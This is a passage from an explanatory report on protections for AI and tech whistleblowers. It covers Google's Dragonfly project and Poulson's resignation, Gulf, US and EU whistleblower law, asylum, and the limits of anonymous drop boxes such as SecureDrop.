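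Until then, only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about the project, and some of them had objected. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer, began a privacy review in January 2017. He warned executives that Chinese users could be interrogated or detained for their searches. His team concluded in its report that Google would find it difficult or impossible to resist official requests for data, or even to tell users about them.

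Zunger expected to present the report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The meeting took place in June 2017 without Zunger, because nobody had told him or the security team about it. By then he had decided to leave Google for another job. Managers told some Dragonfly staff that they could be dismissed for discussing the project with colleagues outside it. Three other sources supported Zunger's account of the executive who opposed his review, but Google's director of security and privacy said publicly that she had not seen anyone sidelined.

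After news of Dragonfly broke, Google restricted access to its documents about the project, according to *Googlers bristle at censoring search for China* (2018), an AFP report. The Intercept (2018), citing three sources, reported that employees circulated a letter calling the moral questions urgent and demanding more disclosure. About 1,400 people signed, many anonymously. They asked for an ombudsman and for information about what they were building.

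An engineer whom Google had asked to work on Dragonfly wrote a memo for colleagues. The engineer counted at least 215 people who seemed to be working on the project full time, which was hard to reconcile with Pichai's description of it as exploratory. The app would link searches to a user's phone number and store their location, and a Chinese partner company would have "unilateral access" to the data. The Intercept (2018) reported that human resources staff ordered employees to delete their copies of the memo, in emails with hidden trackers that showed when each person had read the message.

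### Jack Poulson's resignation

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist at Google's Toronto office, had not worked on Dragonfly and learned of it from the press. But his job was to make search more accurate in different languages, so Google could have used his work in the Chinese app without telling him. AI researchers often have this problem, because the same improvement to a model can be used in many products.

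Poulson raised the matter with his managers, found their answers inadequate and left on 31 August. He thought he was one of about five employees to resign over the project, according to The Intercept (2018). Some colleagues had urged him to wait, since Google might still change its plans. He replied that resigning might influence the company's decision only if he did it before the decision was made.

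In AIWI's case study *Jack Poulson*, Poulson recalls being told in his exit interview that Google could forgive his politics so long as he did nothing unforgivable, such as speaking to the press, which he went on to do.

The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018) describes a letter Poulson sent to the Senate's commerce committee in late September, two days before Google's chief privacy officer was due to testify there. Poulson said he could directly verify that the prototype let the Chinese partner look up a person's searches by phone number. He also said that the code would show users only air quality figures approved by the Chinese government, and that one reviewer believed colleagues had "actively subverted" the privacy review. He had already resigned in protest, and the letter also made him a whistleblower because it gave legislators facts they could put to the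 company.

Poulson faced much milder consequences than Stroud. He gave up a well-paid job but, unlike her, kept his passport. He later founded Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that investigates technology companies' government contracts, and worked as a journalist.

### Why the project ended

In November, a group of 11 employees published a letter under their own names calling on Google to cancel Dragonfly. Within two days, 445 employees had signed it, including two directors and 36 managers. The organisers had previously protested only inside the company because they thought private negotiation would work better. According to The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018), they went public largely because executives would not answer their questions.

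Google's privacy team did the most direct damage to Dragonfly. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory, and Dragonfly's engineers had been using searches made there to work out which results to censor. Company rules required the privacy team to review this use of personal data, but the team learned of it only from the press. Its members confronted the executives in charge, and Google stopped the engineers from using the data. The engineers then had to study Chinese-language searches from places such as Malaysia and the United States, which were a poor substitute. Google also moved several groups of engineers to other projects. Two sources said in December that the dispute had effectively ended the work, according to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018).

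Google's internal rules therefore worked only after someone broke the rule against talking to journalists, because until then the privacy team didn't know about this use of data and couldn't object to it.

The staff may not deserve all the credit for stopping Dragonfly. Google needed approval from Beijing, and the trade war between China and the United States had slowed the talks. Members of Congress from both parties were hostile, and Vice President Mike Pence had demanded that Google end the project. Dragonfly might have stalled even without the staff's protest, or it might have launched in early 2019, as managers had told the engineers to expect.

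Some Google employees doubted that Dragonfly was over. They noticed about 900 changes to its code between December 2018 and February 2019, according to TechSpot (2019), though Google called this inaccurate speculation. In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project, according to the transcript in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019). Google did not rule out building a censored search engine again.

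### What Google's employees in China could not have done

Google's teams in Beijing and Shanghai also worked on Dragonfly. They could raise concerns with managers, as Zunger did, or resign, as Poulson did, but almost everything that put real pressure on Google would have been far more dangerous for them.

The original source risked dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit by talking to a reporter in the United States. A source in Beijing who handed over the same documents could have been charged with supplying trade secrets to a foreign recipient. The documents also concerned talks with Chinese officials, so prosecutors might have called them intelligence. Only a few hundred people would have been suspects in either country, but in China the police could have joined the search for the source.

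Signing the public letter meant opposing the Chinese government's censorship by name. Sending Poulson's letter to the Senate would have been even riskier for a resident of China, who would have been giving a foreign legislature information about a project that needed Beijing's approval. China had no equivalent body to write to, because its legislators were very unlikely to hold a hearing on excessive censorship by a search engine, while American senators could question Google's executives in public.

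The public protests also depended on location. In November 2018, Amnesty International organised demonstrations at Google offices in eight countries and territories, including Hong Kong. A similar protest in Hong Kong would be much riskier today because of the national security law Beijing imposed there in 2020.

Google was also unusually easy to embarrass. It had published AI principles that ruled out technology whose purpose violates human rights, and it needed to keep engineers who could easily find other jobs. DarkMatter had made no such promises, and its main customer wanted the hacking to continue.

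### Secrecy and cybercrime law in the UAE

The Gulf states now recruit foreigners for large AI projects. Abu Dhabi is building Stargate UAE, a data centre complex that involves OpenAI and the Emirati company G42, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. Many of these jobs don't involve surveillance, but the state owns or has close ties to much of the industry, so a complaint about an employer can easily become a complaint about the government.

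The UAE has no general law that protects workers who take concerns to the public. Under its criminal code, people who disclose secrets entrusted to them through their work face at least a year in prison, a fine of at least 20,000 dirhams (about $5,400), or both. Harsher penalties apply to defence secrets. The 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime adds penalties for using computers to obtain or disclose confidential government and business data. It also punishes spreading false news online with at least a year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000), with higher minimums if the news incites opinion against the authorities. These laws apply to foreigners as well as citizens.

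An engineer who emails a failed safety test to a newspaper could be charged both for disclosing company secrets and for how they were sent. If the company insists that the test was misread, prosecutors could add a charge of spreading false news. As in China, exposing a police contract is much riskier than reporting a manager's theft to the police.

Matthew Hedges's case shows how quickly a foreigner can face espionage charges. Hedges, a British doctoral student, was researching Emirati security policy when officials arrested him in May 2018. A court sentenced him to life in prison that November, and the president pardoned him five days later after a diplomatic outcry. He was not a whistleblower and denied being a spy. His nationality probably got him released early, but it didn't prevent his arrest or months of detention.

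### The financial free zones

Two financial free zones, which have their own courts and their own civil and commercial laws, offer better protection. Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) has the newer rules, in force since July 2024. According to SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, these rules protect employees from retaliation and from civil or contractual liability for reporting a known or reasonably suspected breach of a law that applies in the zone. Companies had until 31 May 2025 to make the required arrangements.

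According to the law firm Hadef & Partners, whistleblowers have a right to anonymity and can report to the company or to specified outside bodies. A company that breaks the rules risks public censure, a fine or the loss of its commercial licence. Few of the Chinese rules on whistleblowing carry a threat as serious as losing a licence.

However, the rules cover only some employers. The consultation draft of ADGM's *Whistleblower Protections Regulations* covered disclosures on matters concerning the zone, and ADGM's official guidance applies to establishments of the zone. The rules do not protect an engineer whose employer is registered elsewhere in Abu Dhabi. A large group may have subsidiaries both inside and outside the zone, so an AI worker's protection can depend on which company signed their contract.

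Since 2018, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) has similarly protected people who report breaches of its laws in good faith to the company or to certain authorities. Dubai's financial regulator added more detailed duties in 2022, but only for the firms it supervises, mostly banks, insurers and investment companies. Most AI developers would therefore not benefit from these duties, though a bank's AI team might.

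Federal criminal law applies in both zones. An ADGM employer may be unable to sue a whistleblower for breach of contract, but a prosecutor can still bring charges over government secrets. The zones' rules also protect workers only when they report to certain recipients.

### Saudi Arabia's whistleblower law

Saudi Arabia's nationwide law protecting whistleblowers, witnesses, experts and victims came into force in late June 2024. Gorbacheva and Ozhereleva explain in *Saudi Arabia Adopts a Law on Protection of Whistleblowers* that the law defines a whistleblower as someone who voluntarily provides information suggesting that a crime has happened, is happening or may happen. Including future crimes is useful because workers don't have to wait for the harm before reporting it.

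The law created a protection programme within the public prosecution. The programme can hide a person's identity, move them to another workplace, escort them and let them testify remotely with a disguised voice and image, according to AlRomi, Ihab and Elbadry (2026), in *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026*. People must justify their requests for protection, though investigators and courts can also recommend it. Violating the law carries up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 300,000 riyals (about $80,000), or both, as Argaam's *Saudi Arabia implements law to protect whistle-blowers, victims* (2024) reported when the law took effect. The Law Reporters' *Saudi Arabia Launches Programme to Protect Whistleblowers, Witnesses and Victims* (2026) described the programme as newly introduced in June 2026, so some of these measures may not have been available in the law's first two years.

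On paper, Saudi whistleblower protection law is stronger than anything a Chinese AI engineer can rely on, and it would suit someone who discovers that a supplier bribed an official to buy a faulty system. It does little for a developer who objects to a lawful government project. Saudi prosecutors are unlikely to prosecute anyone for tracking dissidents for the interior ministry, and they would also decide whether the developer needed protection. A separate Saudi law punishes disclosure of classified government information with up to 20 years in prison.

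| Rules | Who can use them | Protected report | Main gap for an AI worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADGM, Abu Dhabi (2024) | Employees reporting on companies in the zone | Suspected breaches of laws that apply there, to the company or specified bodies | Most employers are outside the zone |
| DIFC, Dubai (2018 and 2022) | People reporting on companies in the zone | Breaches of the zone's laws, to the company or certain authorities | The more detailed 2022 rules cover only financial firms |
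| Saudi Arabia (2024) | Anyone reporting a crime | Past, present or future crimes, to the authorities | Harmful but lawful state projects fall outside it |

No AI worker is publicly known to have used any of these rules. They are recent, and a successful confidential report might never become public. But a worker deciding whether to trust the rules has no known example to go by, and in particular none in which the accused was part of the government.

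### When the residence permit depends on the job

Employers in the Gulf can retaliate against foreign staff without involving the police. In the UAE, for example, ordinary work residence depends on sponsorship by an employer. After a dismissal, foreigners typically have one to six months, depending on their permit, to find a new sponsor or leave. Spouses and children usually hold permits that depend on the worker's, so the whole family may have to move if the worker is dismissed for raising concerns.

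Some AI specialists can avoid depending on an employer for residency. The UAE's ten-year "golden visa" doesn't need an employer's sponsorship, and Saudi Arabia offers a similar premium residency. Saudi reforms in 2021 also let many private-sector employees change jobs or leave the country without their employer's consent. Either residency permit gives a worker some protection from a manager's retaliation, but the government can still cancel it.

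Emirati labour law forbids employers from keeping workers' passports. Stroud's experience suggests that such a rule offers little protection if the employer works for an intelligence agency and the worker has nobody to complain to.

An employer can also try to keep an engineer in the country by accusing them of stealing secrets, because Emirati prosecutors can impose a travel ban while they investigate. The engineer may then be stuck there without a job or income. Foreign staff who have already decided to report a government project would do better to leave on an ordinary holiday, without taking the company's files, and speak to a lawyer after they land. The law at home may not protect them, since American whistleblower statutes often do not apply abroad.

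## How far American and European whistleblower laws reach

Liu Meng-Lin, a compliance officer from Taiwan, worked for the healthcare business of Siemens China, a subsidiary of the German company Siemens. He came to believe that colleagues were bribing officials in China and North Korea to sell medical equipment. By his account, he told his superiors, who took away his responsibilities and then his job. He reported the alleged bribery to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, only after he had lost his job.

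Liu sued in New York under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law that forbids employers to retaliate against people who report securities violations. In August 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against him in *Liu v. Siemens*, finding that the law did not protect him. The court therefore did not decide whether Siemens had retaliated.

### Why Liu's claim failed

American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. They assume that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind, and the presumption avoids conflicts with other countries' laws. Under *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, a 2010 Supreme Court case, a court first looks for a clear sign that the statute applies abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's main concern and asks whether the conduct relevant to that concern took place in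 the United States.

Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation does not mention foreign workplaces. Another part of the act gives American courts power over some conduct abroad, and the judges took this as a sign that Congress would have mentioned foreign workplaces in the ban if it had meant to cover them. Liu's case also had little connection to the United States. Liu, a Taiwanese employee, had complained to a Chinese company with a German parent about payments in Asia. The main American connection was that Siemens had shares listed in New York, and the bank in *Morrison* had a similar listing. An AI company can therefore raise money from American investors without its engineers in Shanghai gaining Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation.

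People working abroad don't gain protection under these laws by being American or by working for a subsidiary of an American company. In 2006 another appeals court rejected a claim by Ruben Carnero, an Argentine who worked for Latin American subsidiaries of the American company Boston Scientific. In 2022 a third court rejected the claim of Christopher Garvey, an American lawyer at Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong. Both had relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an older law that protects people who report corporate fraud. Since the courts look mainly at where someone works, these laws protect a Chinese citizen working in San Francisco better than an American working in Shanghai.

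Congress can extend a law abroad. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the main federal law against job discrimination did not protect an American who worked for an oil company in Saudi Arabia. Congress amended the law within the year to cover American citizens working abroad for American-controlled companies, except where compliance would break local law. But that amendment would not have helped someone like Liu, who was not American and did not work for an American company.

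### Rewards for informants abroad

Less than six weeks after Liu lost, the SEC awarded $30–35 million to a whistleblower living outside the United States. It was the programme's largest award up to then and its fourth to someone living abroad, according to the SEC (2014).

A footnote in the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2014) explains why *Liu* did not prevent this. The ban on retaliation governs the employment relationship, which in Liu's case was in Asia, whereas the reward programme supports the enforcement of American securities law, which the SEC carries out in the United States. If a tip leads to a successful case there, it does not matter where the informant lives, where they sent the tip from, or whether all the misconduct happened abroad. The court in *Liu* had remarked that paying foreign informants intrudes less on other countries than telling companies there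 how to treat their staff.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. The smallest award is therefore about $100,000 if the SEC collects everything, which is about 70% of the maximum that China's securities regulator pays for a tip. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists China among the five foreign countries that sent the most tips. It also notes that violations with a foreign element can justify a larger award, because they are harder to detect without an informant's help.

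This programme still covers only securities cases. An engineer might qualify by showing that a company listed in New York had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not by showing that an unlisted company had released a dangerous model. As in China, the informant also depends on the agency to bring a case. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, the fewest in more than three decades, although it awarded over $158 million to 65 people. Even a successful case may pay the whistleblower nothing. In fiscal 2025, one whistleblower had saved investigators a great deal of time, but the SEC had collected no money to fund an award.

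The SEC's rules on delay disadvantage people who have reason to be afraid of reporting. The SEC cut the 2014 award because the whistleblower had waited too long, and it rejected the excuse that they hadn't known whether the agency would act. In a later case, according to the National Law Review, it was more lenient about delay, partly because the whistleblower was a foreign national working abroad who probably could not bring a retaliation claim after *Liu*. The SEC could not change that law, so it was in effect using the award to compensate for the missing protection.

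Congress has considered a similar programme for export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay informants 10–30% of the fines collected from violators, and it expressly includes informants who are not American citizens. Informants could report anonymously but might have to identify themselves to collect a reward. Officials would have 60 days to judge whether a report was credible. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), but the House of Representatives must also approve it.

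An engineer in Shanghai who knows how a data centre got its smuggled chips would be an obvious candidate for a reward. The bill excludes people on American sanctions and export blacklists, but not someone merely because their employer is on one. It also bars rewards for information obtained by breaking American federal or state criminal law, but it does not mention foreign law, so breaking Chinese secrecy rules would not automatically disqualify the engineer. Collecting the fine could be harder, because a Chinese smuggler may have no assets that American officials can reach, though a distributor with American business probably has some.

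The same bill forbids employers to retaliate and offers reinstatement and double back pay. It mentions foreign citizens, but many of them work in the United States, so the mention doesn't clearly state that the bill covers foreign workplaces. A court could easily read this part of the bill as the judges in *Liu* read Dodd-Frank.

### What the American AI laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the best-known American law for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). The definition covers a safety engineer but not a salesperson who happens to see a suppressed test report.

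SB 53 protects two kinds of report. The first concerns breaches of the law itself, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and their assessments of catastrophic risk. The second concerns a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarises a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of several listed ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

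The list excludes some serious dangers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written about an earlier draft, gives the example of a model that offers terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. Neither that draft nor the final law covers this case, even though the final law lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50. Ganz and Koch recommend replacing such lists with protection for reports of any comparable danger.

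SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and to send them monthly updates. Other employees in California can rely on an older state law that protects reports of any legal violation, whether made internally or to the government. SB 53 made some dishonesty about AI risk illegal, so the older law now protects more of the people who report it.

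Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, but the state's general whistleblower statute may matter as much to an ordinary employee. LawAI notes that the statute protects anyone employed in the state who believes in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not limit the danger to listed causes.

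The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar standard across the country. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal law, or a security flaw that could let others steal its technology. Companies could not use contracts to take these rights away. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the bill covers reports to the government or within the company, but not reports to journalists, and probably not reports of highly speculative dangers.

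Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

Federal law could also weaken the state protections. A package of House bills would, for three years, override state rules on how developers build AI models. One sponsor's office said the package would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. It is unclear whether such a law would remove SB 53's whistleblower protection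 or only its duties for developers.

None of these laws is likely to protect someone who works abroad. Courts in California and Illinois presume that state statutes don't apply outside the state, and federal judges would treat the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as they treated Dodd-Frank unless Congress clearly stated that it applies abroad. Foreign staff inside the United States are covered, but they can lose their visas if they are dismissed. Ganz and Koch therefore propose letting them stay while they pursue a claim. A Chinese engineer in California who lost a visa might have to go home to a government that knows about the disclosure.

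### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously. Cleary Gottlieb notes that reports go directly to the Commission's AI Office rather than to a national authority. Someone in Shanghai can use the tool and write in any official EU language.

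Protection from retaliation comes from a separate law, the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. Before then it covered only some AI matters, such as product safety and personal data. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, including those who report anonymously and are later identified by their employer. It can also protect people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. Ganz and Koch call such protection unprecedented in the United States and do not recommend it there.

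The range of reportable breaches is also changing. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and developers of the most capable ones must test them and reduce serious risks. An engineer who knows that a company hid the results of such a test would already have something to report.

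The EU Whistleblower Directive has no rule for workers outside Europe. Member states carry it out through their own employment laws, and their courts have little power over a company in Shanghai that dismisses an engineer there. If a European company employs the engineer directly, the engineer can sue it in its home country, but the judges may have to apply Chinese employment law. If the employer is a Chinese subsidiary, the engineer may not be able to sue the European company at all.

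### One engineer, three employers

Suppose a safety engineer in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi finds that their employer has hidden a test in which its model gave useful help with making a biological weapon. SB 53 lists this danger, and the engineer's job is to assess such risks. The engineer's options depend mostly on who the employer is.

| Employer | Foreign authority that could act | Possible reward | Foreign job protection |
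|---|---|---|---|
| A local company with no foreign business | Probably none | None | None |
| A subsidiary of a California developer | California's attorney general, against the parent | From the SEC, if the parent misled investors | Very unlikely |
| A company selling its model in the EU | The EU AI Office | None under the AI Act | Doubtful, unless the employer is European |

Foreign law offers almost nothing to the engineer at the local company. If the company sells shares in New York, as Alibaba does, the SEC can act on false statements it makes to investors about safety. The engineer could earn a reward for reporting such statements but would have no claim under American law if the company fired them.

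If the employer is a subsidiary of a California developer, the parent's internal reporting channel may be the engineer's most useful option. The subsidiary's managers can suppress a complaint, but a safety team in California has its own legal duties and can stop a release. The engineer should first find out whether the channel is open to staff of foreign subsidiaries and who can read the reports. They could also send evidence to California's attorney general, who can use it to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the parent, even if the state can't protect the engineer.

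The engineer at the third employer has the clearest place to report a safety problem as such, without having to show that investors lost money. The AI Office can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model from the European market. But the AI Office pays no reward, and the employer could still suspect the engineer of making an anonymous report.

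The engineer's location matters more for the legal protections and risks they face at home. In Abu Dhabi, the local financial free zone bans retaliation by employers registered there, and this ban protects the engineer more than any of the American laws do. In Shanghai, sending the file abroad may be a crime.

Since 2016, American law has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. LawAI notes that this immunity does not cover reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation. It also does not protect anyone from prosecution in China.

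### Asylum for people who expose corruption

Since foreign laws offer such weak job protection, a whistleblower who flees abroad may need the right to stay there more than the right to get their job back. Asylum can provide that, but no country grants it for whistleblowing alone. Under the Refugee Convention, applicants must have a well-founded fear of persecution in their home country because of their race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. Most whistleblowers would have to rely on political opinion.

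American courts have accepted that exposing corruption can express a political opinion. In *Grava v. INS* (2000), a Filipino customs officer had reported his superiors. The appeals court said that whistleblowing at work is not always political, but can be when the corruption is closely tied to how the government operates. The officer did not need to belong to a party or hold a political theory. Five years later, in *Zhang v. Gonzales*, another court asked whether a Chinese applicant had challenged a governing institution or only isolated corruption by a few officials. Opposition to widespread corruption could count as political if it went beyond protecting his own interests.

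The applicant also has to prove why the persecutors want to harm them. Under a 2005 law, political opinion must be at least one central reason. In *Matter of N-M-* (2011), the main American immigration appeals board warned that showing that officials retaliated and that the corruption had some link to the political system is not enough, because officials may only want to silence a witness who could send them to prison. The board looks at whether the applicant did things that others would see as expressing anti-corruption beliefs, any evidence of the persecutors' motives, and how pervasive corruption is in the regime. A threat in which officials call the applicant a traitor or an enemy of the Party would therefore help the case much more than one in which they demand the return of documents.

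European law defines political opinion broadly, as a view on the people or bodies who might persecute the asylum applicant, or on their policies and methods. A 2023 case from Lithuania concerned a man who had defended his business interests against private opponents with corrupt links to officials. The EU's highest court held that this could count as a political opinion if those who could have him prosecuted saw it as opposition. The ruling helps someone who accuses a private AI company with friends in government.

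Asylum law is most useful in the cases where domestic reporting channels are worst. A worker who exposes a police surveillance system probably has a better asylum claim than one who exposes a faked safety test, because exposing the system plainly criticises government policy. The worker who exposes the test may have helped the government catch a company that deceived it, and would need to show that officials sided with the company for political reasons.

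Dismissal alone is usually not serious enough to count as persecution. Prison can be, but states may punish people who reveal real secrets, so the applicant has to show that the charge is a pretext or that the punishment is far out of proportion. Evidence that officials classified the material only after the disclosure, or ignored similar leaks by loyal staff, would help.

Asylum also has practical limits. Applicants generally have to reach the host country first, which exit restrictions may prevent, and in the United States they normally have a year after arrival to apply. Asylum also depends on danger in the applicant's country of nationality, and most AI engineers in Abu Dhabi are foreigners. An Indian engineer who fears arrest in the UAE would probably not qualify, because they can go home to India. A decision can take years, and relatives at home remain at risk during that time.

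### Should the laws reach further?

One argument for extending protection abroad is that models cross borders easily. A model tested in Abu Dhabi can be available in Chicago the same afternoon, and its testers may be the people best placed to warn users there. If job protection stops at the border, a company can also escape it by moving sensitive tests to a foreign subsidiary, and the staff who run those tests are unprotected whatever the reason for the move. In addition, a company that wants American investors or European customers has already agreed to follow some American or European rules.

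One objection is that courts cannot do much for a worker abroad. A judge in New York can order Siemens to reinstate a compliance officer in Shanghai, but cannot get him a work permit or make the Chinese subsidiary give him real work. Damages would be easier to enforce, because a court could order an American parent company to pay them from its American assets, and the worker could collect them after leaving the country. This would work for subsidiaries of American companies, but not for a local company with no assets in the United States.

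Sovereignty is a harder problem. Americans would object if Beijing gave staff at a San Francisco laboratory the right to sue there after being fired for reporting to a Chinese ministry. China already restricts reports going abroad. Its securities law forbids people to give foreign parties documents about securities business without official approval, and its data law forbids them to give foreign law enforcement data stored in China without permission. An American statute that encouraged such reports would encourage people to break both laws and risk prosecution for espionage. A reward would add to that risk, because prosecutors in an espionage case would look for payments from a foreign government.

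Congress could copy the exception in the discrimination law and excuse employers for actions that local law requires. That would reduce the conflict, but under authoritarian rule it might also remove most of the protection. A subsidiary could say that secrecy law required it to dismiss the engineer, and an official would probably confirm it.

A wider law might also mislead the people it was meant to help. An engineer in Shanghai who reads that American law protects foreign whistleblowers may not realise that it protects them only from their employer. Liu, who had worked for a foreign company, sued over a lost job. If an engineer whose customer is the police were dismissed and detained, an American court could at most award damages for the dismissal and could not secure the engineer's release.

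## Independent channels: anonymous drop boxes, support groups and the press

Foreign law can do little for an engineer in Shanghai or Moscow once the employer knows who spoke. Independent channels are meant to keep the employer from finding out. Many newsrooms run an anonymous drop box, a website where people can send messages and files without identifying themselves. Several support groups also offer advice, lawyers or shelter.

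### How an anonymous drop box works

The best-known drop box software is SecureDrop, which the programmer Aaron Swartz began in 2012. *The New Yorker* launched the first version in 2013, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American nonprofit, now maintains it. Any news organisation can install it for free but must buy and run its own servers.

A source opens the newsroom's drop box in Tor Browser, which sends the connection through several volunteers' computers. None of these computers has enough information to identify both the user and the site they are visiting. The source's internet provider can see that someone is using Tor, when they use it and roughly how much data they send, but not where it goes. Tor also hides the connection's origin from the newsroom's server.

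The site gives the source a codename, which serves as both username and password. The source uploads files and logs in later to read any replies. The journalist has no email address or phone number for the source, so a source who forgets the codename loses contact with the journalist.

The SecureDrop server encrypts each submission as it arrives and stores it encrypted. According to SecureDrop, the software doesn't record visitors' internet addresses or details of their computers, and it keeps only the date and time of each source's latest message. A journalist downloads the files, decrypts them on a computer that's not connected to the internet, and sees the documents, the messages and anything the source reveals in them.

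According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, which describes an older version of the software, an intruder who secretly controlled the server could read codenames and messages as they came in. Unencrypted submissions could also remain in the server's memory for up to 24 hours.

GlobaLeaks, another free program, also runs companies' internal hotlines and human rights groups' reporting sites, so its protection depends more on how each organisation sets it up. Some let people report through an ordinary browser, which is easier but can leave a record of their internet address. For groups that work in dangerous places, GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* recommends that the recipients hide their identities too. This protects the recipients but makes it harder for a source to tell a human rights group from a police sting.

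### The threat that drop boxes were built for

Investigators often find a source through a phone or email company, which may hand over records without the journalist knowing. SecureDrop's designers were responding to American leak prosecutions that used such records, but authoritarian governments use them too. The court judgment against Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist who emailed a propaganda instruction abroad, cited Yahoo account records that tied the email to his newspaper's office.

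A drop box lets a source contact a newsroom without going through a phone or email company, so police have to demand the records from the newsroom, which can challenge the order. SecureDrop doesn't let organisations share a server, because an outside operator might receive a legal order without their knowledge. A newsroom that loses its challenge still has little to hand over. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025), a talk about the software's future, explains that people can't reveal a source's identity if they don't know it.

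This design depends on the newsroom being willing and able to resist. A newspaper in Beijing or Moscow cannot resist, since police could seize its servers or order staff to keep the drop box running as a trap. A source there has to contact a newsroom abroad over a network that the state monitors.

### What surveillance can still reveal

China blocks ordinary connections to Tor, and Russia began blocking Tor in 2021. Users can try unlisted entry points that disguise the traffic, but censors look for those too, and the Geedge files describe work on blocking a similar tool. Where few people use Tor, using it attracts attention. In 2013 a Harvard student sent hoax bomb threats through Tor to get out of an exam. The university's network records showed that he had been using Tor shortly before the emails arrived, and he confessed. Investigators did not have to break Tor's encryption.

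Identity checks make it harder to use public networks anonymously. AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the guide to a service for AI insiders, suggests connecting through a public network, such as one in a café that the person doesn't visit regularly. In China, public Wi-Fi usually requires a phone number, and phone companies check customers' identity documents and scan their faces before selling them a SIM card. Cameras may also record the visit. The checks are heaviest in Xinjiang, where the traveller Guan Heng had to register several times and use facial recognition to check into a hotel, according to Human Rights in China's *Man who filmed Uyghur concentration camps now fights for his own freedom*.

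Drop boxes also can't protect a source whose own computer or room is under surveillance. Monitoring software on a laptop can record what someone types before Tor encrypts it. Psst, a support group for insiders, warns that a workplace app on a personal phone can expose the phone's owner to their employer. Police who seize a computer may find traces of Tor Browser, though usually not of the sites visited. Those traces prove little, but police who don't need to convince an independent judge may still interrogate the source because of them. If the police also find the source's codename written down, they can read any replies the source hasn't deleted and pose as the source in messages to the journalist.

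Leaked documents can identify the person who copied them. Files often contain metadata, which GlobaLeaks keeps by default because it may be part of the evidence. Companies can also add identifying marks, like the staff IDs in Alibaba's watermarks. GlobaLeaks acknowledges that it can't protect people who send material that only they had, or that only they had opened recently.

### From 400 suspects to six

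Suppose an engineer sends a foreign newspaper an internal report on a failed safety test, and the company works out which evening it was sent. Company records show that 400 staff had access to the file and 60 opened it. Six of those 60 used a foreign connection that evening. Encrypting the message would not stop the company from narrowing its search to these six people, because investigators can do so without reading the message.

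All six people in the log may be innocent, because the engineer could have photographed the report on a colleague's screen, in which case the log would contain the colleague's name instead of the engineer's. In a country with independent courts, the company would need more evidence to prove its case against any of the six. Under authoritarian rule, the police can detain them all, search their phones and question their relatives.

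The newspaper can affect these numbers more than the drop box can. If its story doesn't reveal which report it relied on, investigators can't use that file's access log to narrow their search, and they are left with one in ten of 400 people, or 40.

Uncertainty about the date also helps protect the source. Suppose investigators know which file leaked, but only that it left sometime in a 30-day period. If each of the 60 people has a one-in-ten chance of using a foreign connection on any evening, about 57 of them will have used one at least once in that period. This estimate is optimistic because people have habits. If the same six engineers use a foreign connection every night and nobody else does, the source gains nothing by waiting.

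### How sources came under suspicion

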